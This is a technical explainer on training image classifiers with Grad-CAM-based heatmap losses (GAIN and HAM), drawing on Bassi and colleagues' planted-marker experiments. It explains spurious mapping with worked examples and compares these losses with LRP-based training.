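Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so a heatmap loss applied to them avoids the noise of input gradients, and the backward pass can stop at a late layer. Two published methods, GAIN and HAM, train classifiers on maps of this kind. When Bassi and colleagues tested both on images with planted markers, most of the trained classifiers had clean Grad-CAM maps but still relied on the markers.

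### The two heatmap losses of GAIN

*Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the guided attention inference network (GAIN), mainly to locate whole objects. An ordinary classifier's Grad-CAM map often covers only an object's most distinctive part, which makes it a poor starting point for software that outlines objects.

The first heatmap loss, called attention mining, erases whatever the map highlights and classifies what is left. If $Q^c$ is the Grad-CAM map for class $c$, enlarged to the size of the image $x$, then

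$$x^{*c}=x-T(Q^c)\odot x,\qquad T(Q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega(Q-\sigma)}},\qquad L_{am}=\frac1n\sum_c s_c(x^{*c})$$

The function $T$ is a soft threshold, close to 1 where the map exceeds $\sigma$ and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sum runs over the $n$ classes present in the image, and $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. If the network still recognises a boat after the erasure, the map missed something the network uses. The loss then pushes the map to cover more, or the network to rely less on what remains, regardless of which parts of the image are legitimate evidence.

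The second loss, external supervision, adds that information by comparing the map with a foreground mask $M^c$:

$$L_e=\frac1n\sum_c\big(Q^c-M^c\big)^2$$

This differs from the background penalties in RRR and ISNet because it rewards high scores over the whole foreground as well as low scores outside it. The total loss is the classification loss plus $L_{am}$ plus $10\,L_e$. Li and colleagues had masks for only a small part of their training images, whereas Bassi and colleagues supplied one for every image.

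### The losses of HAM

*Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (Ouyang, Karanam and colleagues, 2021) introduces hierarchical attention mining (HAM), a method for locating abnormalities when radiologists have drawn boxes on only a few X-rays. The network has one output for whether anything is abnormal and one for each type of abnormality. It computes a class activation map for each output by weighting the late feature maps with the final layer's weights. HAM pools each feature map with a smooth version of the maximum, whose derivatives over all positions add up to 1, so its maps equal Grad-CAM maps up to a constant factor.

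Let $M^p$ be the map for "anything abnormal" and $M^k$ the map for abnormality $k$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $M^u$ takes, at each position, the highest value among the maps of the $N$ abnormalities present. With all inner sums running over positions, the three heatmap losses are

$$L_{bound}=\frac1N\sum_k\Big(1-\frac{\sum\min(M^p,M^k)\,T(M^k)}{\sum M^k}\Big),\qquad L_{union}=1-\frac{\sum\min(M^p,M^u)\,T(M^p)}{\sum M^p}$$

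$$L_{amse}=\frac1N\sum_k\frac{\sum\big(T(M^k)-G^k\big)^2}{\sum T(M^k)+\sum G^k}$$

where $G^k$ is 1 inside the radiologist's box and 0 outside. The bound loss keeps each specific map inside the general one, and the union loss stops the general map from spreading beyond the specific ones. Neither offers any protection against a marker, because both can reach a low value if all the maps sit on it. Only $L_{amse}$ uses the boxes, so only that term can tell a lesion from a metal letter. Ouyang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.5 and the other two a weight of 0.001 each.

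### How a marker can end up in the foreground

A Grad-CAM map shows where activations are in a late layer of the network. When the map is enlarged to the size of the image, the pixels under an activation may not be the ones that produced it, because units in a deep network can respond to distant parts of the image. For example, the last convolution of VGG-19 has a receptive field 252 pixels wide, which is wider than a 224-pixel image, so a unit at the centre of the grid can respond to a marker in the corner of the image.

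Convolutions can also move an activation across the grid. A 3-by-3 filter whose only nonzero weight is in the middle-left cell copies a feature map one cell to the right. The last block of DenseNet121 has sixteen 3-by-3 convolutions on a 7-by-7 grid, which is more than enough to move an activation the three diagonal steps from a corner to the centre. Bassi and colleagues call it spurious mapping when a network learns to place background information at foreground positions in this way.

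Three pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose each unit in the last layer copies the pixel to its left, and the logit is the sum of the units:

$$A_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i-1}),\qquad y=A_1+A_2+A_3,\qquad x_0=0$$

The image is $x=(5,0,0)$, where pixel 1 is a background marker and pixel 2 is the foreground. The activations are $(0,5,0)$ and the logit is 5.

The derivative of the logit with respect to each $A_i$ is 1, so the average gradient is 1 and the Grad-CAM map is $(0,5,0)$, which lies entirely on the foreground. But deleting pixel 1 lowers the logit to 0, and pixel 2 contributes nothing.

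Gradient\*Input gives $(5,0,0)$, because the logit rises one for one with pixel 1 and the other two pixels are black. LRP-0 gives the same result. The logit passes its relevance of 5 to the second unit, which passes all of it to pixel 1, the only pixel that contributed to that unit. The other units have no relevance to pass on, so their $0/0$ terms count as zero. LRP-ε with $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives pixel 1 slightly less than 5.

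A network with $A_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, where each activation depends only on the input at its own position, has the same activations, logit and Grad-CAM map when applied to the image $(0,5,0)$. A loss that depends only on that map and the mask is therefore the same for both networks. The classification loss can differ, and it favours the network that uses the marker if the marker is the easier clue.

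Attention mining does catch this simple arrangement. Erasing pixel 2, which the map highlights, leaves the image at $(5,0,0)$ with a score of 5, so $L_{am}$ is high. A slightly more elaborate network evades both losses. Suppose the object makes pixel 2 equal to 5, and the second unit computes

$$A_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-5)$$

while the other two units stay at zero. With the marker and the object both present, $A_2$ is 5 and the Grad-CAM map again covers only the foreground. Erasing the object lowers the score to 0, which satisfies attention mining, but deleting the marker also lowers it to 0. This unit detects that some object is there and lets the marker decide the class. Gradient\*Input gives $(5,5,0)$, so the marker is still visible at the pixels.

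There is evidence that a network can learn to locate the foreground and still rely on the background to classify. Bassi and colleagues trained a network with one output that outlined the lungs and another that classified the X-ray. On marked images, its outlines had an overlap of 0.886 with the lung masks (the shared area divided by the combined area), almost the same as the 0.893 it reached when trained and tested without markers. But its classification macro-F1 fell from 0.667 with the usual markers to 0.341 without them and 0.156 with misleading ones.

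### Classifiers that followed the marker

The table compares GAIN with ordinary training in the planted-marker experiments of Bassi and colleagues. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Images and backbone | Training | Biased | Standard | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, VGG-19 | Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
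| Chest X-rays, DenseNet121 | GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Faces, DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
| Faces, DenseNet121 | GAIN | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |

GAIN made almost no difference on the dogs. On the faces, it removed much of the marker's influence, but the score still dropped by a quarter of a point between the biased and deceiving sets. The smaller drop on the X-rays does not show that the classifier was robust, because a score of 0.410 with helpful markers present means that it had learned little.

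In all three experiments, the Grad-CAM maps showed no attention to the markers, but LRP maps of the same classifiers showed some. Raising the weight of the mask loss to as much as 10,000 did not effectively close the gaps in the scores.

GAIN also helped little against natural background bias. On COVID-19 X-rays from outside hospitals, its macro-F1 was 0.466, below the ordinary DenseNet121's 0.546. On outside tuberculosis images, its AUC was 0.676, above the ordinary network's 0.576 but below ISNet's 0.809.

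HAM failed in a similar way. Bassi and colleagues trained it on part of CheXpert, adding a different marker for each of six labels, and tested it on MIMIC, a dataset from a Massachusetts hospital. Its AUC was 0.951 when the test images carried the markers and 0.627 when they did not. An ordinary DenseNet121 scored 0.970 and 0.622. In the published examples, HAM's Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologist's annotations well, but its LRP maps concentrated on the markers.

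This was a hard test for HAM, though. There were 1,769 lesion masks for 112,179 images, so $L_{amse}$ could not be applied to at least 98% of the images. ISNet scored 0.700 with and without markers, but it had a lung mask for every image. Bassi and colleagues also used smaller images and a higher learning rate than HAM's developers had, and they point out that the developers never claimed resistance to background bias. The result shows that HAM still used the markers when few images had masks, but it is weaker evidence of what HAM would do with a mask for every image.

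### Cases where training on Grad-CAM worked

Training on Grad-CAM does not always fail. In a later experiment, Bassi and colleagues trained classifiers with a ResNet50 backbone on images of 120 dog breeds, adding a number that identified the breed to each background. The ordinary classifier had an AUC of 1 on the biased set, 0.547 on the standard set and 0.454 on the deceiving set. GAIN, which trains on Grad-CAM, had AUCs of 0.804, 0.803 and 0.803 on the same sets.

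These are AUCs, so they aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above, but the ordinary classifier's collapse shows that the AUC was sensitive enough to reveal the shortcut. GAIN kept its classifier from relying on the background in this test, and it almost matched the 0.809 of an ordinary ResNet50 trained without the numbers. Some competing methods did better (the Dual version of Faster ISNet reached 0.905), so Bassi and colleagues describe GAIN as trading accuracy for robustness.

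Several things differed from the earlier dog experiment, including the backbone, the number of classes, the kind of marker and the weight of the mask loss, which was 100 instead of 10. The weight could matter because a marker 22 pixels wide covers only about 1% of a 224-by-224 image. Even at full brightness in the Grad-CAM map, it would add about 0.1 to the total loss at a weight of 10, and about 1 at a weight of 100. But much higher weights had not fixed GAIN's failure in the earlier experiments, so the weight can't be the whole explanation. Bassi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM training leads to spurious mapping unpredictably.

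Li and colleagues had also reported successes, and they tested the classifier's behaviour instead of relying on the maps. Their classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC photographs, in which boats usually appear with water. They collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and tested whether each version of the classifier detected a boat.

| Training | Boats without water, correct | Water without boats, correct |
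|---|---|---|
| No heatmap loss | 42% | 30% |
| Attention mining only | 48% | 62% |
| Also masks for 9 boat images | 64% | 68% |
| Also masks for 78 boat images | 84% | 84% |

Attention mining alone mainly reduced false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest that it made the network rely on both the boat and the water, so water alone was no longer enough. Recognition of boats on dry land improved much more once training also included masks marking the boat.

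In a second experiment, they trained networks on 700 images to classify the orientation of a nearly symmetrical industrial camera. The ordinary network was close to 100% correct on photographs similar to the training images, but close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on photographs with new viewpoints and backgrounds. GAIN, trained with boxes around the informative parts in 40 of the images, classified every test photograph correctly.

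Li and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whereas the failed experiments by Bassi and colleagues started from random weights. If a network can already recognise boats, training may more easily lead it to rely on them than to rely on the water in a way that Grad-CAM doesn't show. Nobody has tested this for GAIN, and pretraining by itself gives no protection. When Bassi and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet and then trained it on marked X-rays, its deceiving score fell from 0.327 to 0.031. On marked faces it fell from 0.531 to 0.456.

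In 2020, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported another success with a Grad-CAM version of the RRR loss. They applied it to a plant disease classifier that had relied on the leaf's surroundings, and the heatmaps moved to the leaf tissue. That shift is weaker evidence than a test on boats out of water, because the loss optimises the heatmaps themselves and spurious mapping would also move them.

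Medical imaging researchers have adopted this kind of guidance, often to get better maps. In an ablation study, which adds a method's components one at a time, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often the mapped region overlapped the radiologist's box by at least a tenth of their combined area. Adding the general map and the bound and union losses raised this share from 0.61 to 0.70, while the mean AUC for diagnosis went from 0.818 to 0.819. The gain in overlap, measured on new images, is useful to a radiologist who wants to find the lesion, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis depends more on the lesion than before.

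Other groups have reused GAIN's losses with different sources of masks. *Looking in the Right place for Anomalies* (2020) compares Grad-CAM maps with boxes that a system derives from text. *Lesion-Specific Prediction with Discriminator-Based Supervised Guided Attention Module Enabled GANs* (2022) applies the mask loss to a network that distinguishes real brain scans from generated ones, to make it rely on multiple sclerosis lesions. In both cases, one would have to check the network's behaviour before a close match between map and mask could count as evidence of what the network uses.

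### Faults that need no heatmap training

Grad-CAM can also mislead when the network was never trained on it. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin pointed out in 2020 that averaging the gradient over each feature map can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then sums the products across feature maps.

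Suppose a feature map has two positions, with activations of 4 at the top and 6 at the bottom, and the final layer gives the top a weight of 1 and the bottom a weight of 0. The logit is 4, all of it from the top. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives scores of 2 and 3, so the unused bottom position looks more important. HiResCAM gives scores of 4 and 0.

Magamed Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed this in an actual image classifier in 2024. They built a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, but Grad-CAM and several related methods still gave that part positive scores. A developer who saw such a map might wrongly conclude that the background affected the decision.

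Averaging the gradients can also hide a region. If the gradients within a feature map cancel out, Grad-CAM leaves out the whole map, even if a marker in one corner raises the logit. HiResCAM would still show the marker.

These faults arise only where the gradient varies within a feature map, as it can in VGG networks. The gradient doesn't vary within the last feature maps of DenseNet121 and ResNet50, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap there, except that Grad-CAM removes negative scores. HiResCAM therefore doesn't fix spurious mapping. In the three-pixel network it gives $(0,5,0)$, the same as Grad-CAM.

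### Whether anyone has observed spurious mapping

Three observations support spurious mapping: the scores fell when the markers disappeared or changed class, the Grad-CAM maps showed nothing at the markers, and the LRP maps highlighted them. The first two are enough to establish that the Grad-CAM maps were misleading, because the scores don't depend on any heatmap method. The LRP maps are useful further evidence because GAIN's training did not optimise them. But none of the three observations shows where in the late layers the information about the marker was.

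Other mechanisms could produce the same conflict. The dog experiment used a VGG-19 backbone, so the marker's activation could have stayed in its own corner and been averaged out of the map. This cancellation would lower the mask loss, just as moving the activation does.

That explanation can't apply to DenseNet121, which Bassi and colleagues used for the X-rays and faces, but others can. GAIN makes maps only for the classes that are present, so a marker can affect the prediction without showing up in them by lowering the logits of absent classes. Grad-CAM also sets negative scores to zero. Suppose a background cell contributes −3 to the "pug" logit when the pug marker is missing and 0 when it is present. The marker raises the logit by 3, but Grad-CAM shows zero at that cell in both cases.

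Bassi and colleagues tried to close these last two routes, without success, which makes spurious mapping the most plausible explanation for the DenseNet121 results. One could test this more directly by running a trained classifier on two copies of an image, one with the marker and one without, and recording the last feature maps. One could then replace only the foreground cells in the unmarked copy's maps with those from the marked copy, and use the final layer to compute the prediction. If the prediction changed as it does when the marker is added to the image, the information would have to be at the foreground positions. Replacing only the background cells would test whether the information is at the background positions instead.

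### Repairs and their limits

Bassi and colleagues tried two changes to GAIN. One replaced the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM with the absolute value, so that the mask loss could penalise negative evidence in the background. The other applied the mask loss to the maps of all classes, not just those present. Neither improved results on outside data, and the classifiers still used the background. These changes would make no difference in the three-pixel network either, because the score at the background position is exactly zero, and so is its absolute value.

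They also considered computing the map at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, but rejected the idea on theoretical grounds. Early layers represent simple features such as edges and textures. A loss applied there would force the network to separate foreground from background before it had enough layers to recognise a dog or a lung. Limiting the receptive field throughout the network would restrict its depth and capacity.

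Receptive field sizes still give the idea some support. In VGG-19, units at the end of the third of five convolutional blocks have receptive fields 48 pixels wide, so an activation there can lie at most about 24 pixels from its cause. A marker in the far corner could no longer affect activations over a dog in the centre, although background right next to the dog could. However, the gradient varies between positions at such a layer, even in DenseNet121, so Grad-CAM's averaging problem would return. A fair test would need to multiply gradients and activations position by position, as HiResCAM does, and take the absolute value.

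Another option is to keep GAIN's losses and choose the final classifier by its score on images with missing or misleading markers. This would reject a classifier that has learned spurious mapping from a marker the developer knows about, though it wouldn't prevent the classifier from learning it. The mask loss can't be used to reject such a classifier because the loss would be low.

### How far the immunity of LRP goes

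Bassi and colleagues write that training on LRP is immune to spurious mapping, and their argument is sound for the mechanism itself. LRP traces a late activation back through the weights to the pixels that contributed to it, rather than assigning it to the pixels underneath, so moving the activation across the grid doesn't move the relevance at the input. The three-pixel network is a minimal example of this.

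The same argument applies to Gradient\*Input and, less directly, to input gradients, because they also go back to the pixels. The protection against spurious mapping comes from computing the loss at the input, so it is not specific to LRP-ε, although LRP-ε also damps some of the noise in the heatmap.

The argument also does not cover flat responses, very weak activations or cancellation between classes, each of which can keep a marker's relevance low without any displacement. Bassi and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind with an early version of their loss, which penalised the ratio of background to foreground relevance but did not limit the foreground's total. The network inflated the foreground relevance with a chessboard pattern of positive and negative values and continued to use the background.

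GAIN failed and this early LRP loss was gamed for the same reason. Training minimizes a loss, and a network with millions of weights can often reduce that loss without changing what it relies on. Researchers have also shown that deliberate retraining can alter a network's LRP maps while leaving its predictions nearly unchanged. The main evidence that ISNet ignores the background therefore comes from marker tests, such as the one on MIMIC in which it scored 0.700 with and without markers. Such tests would be needed even if its heatmaps highlighted nothing in the background.
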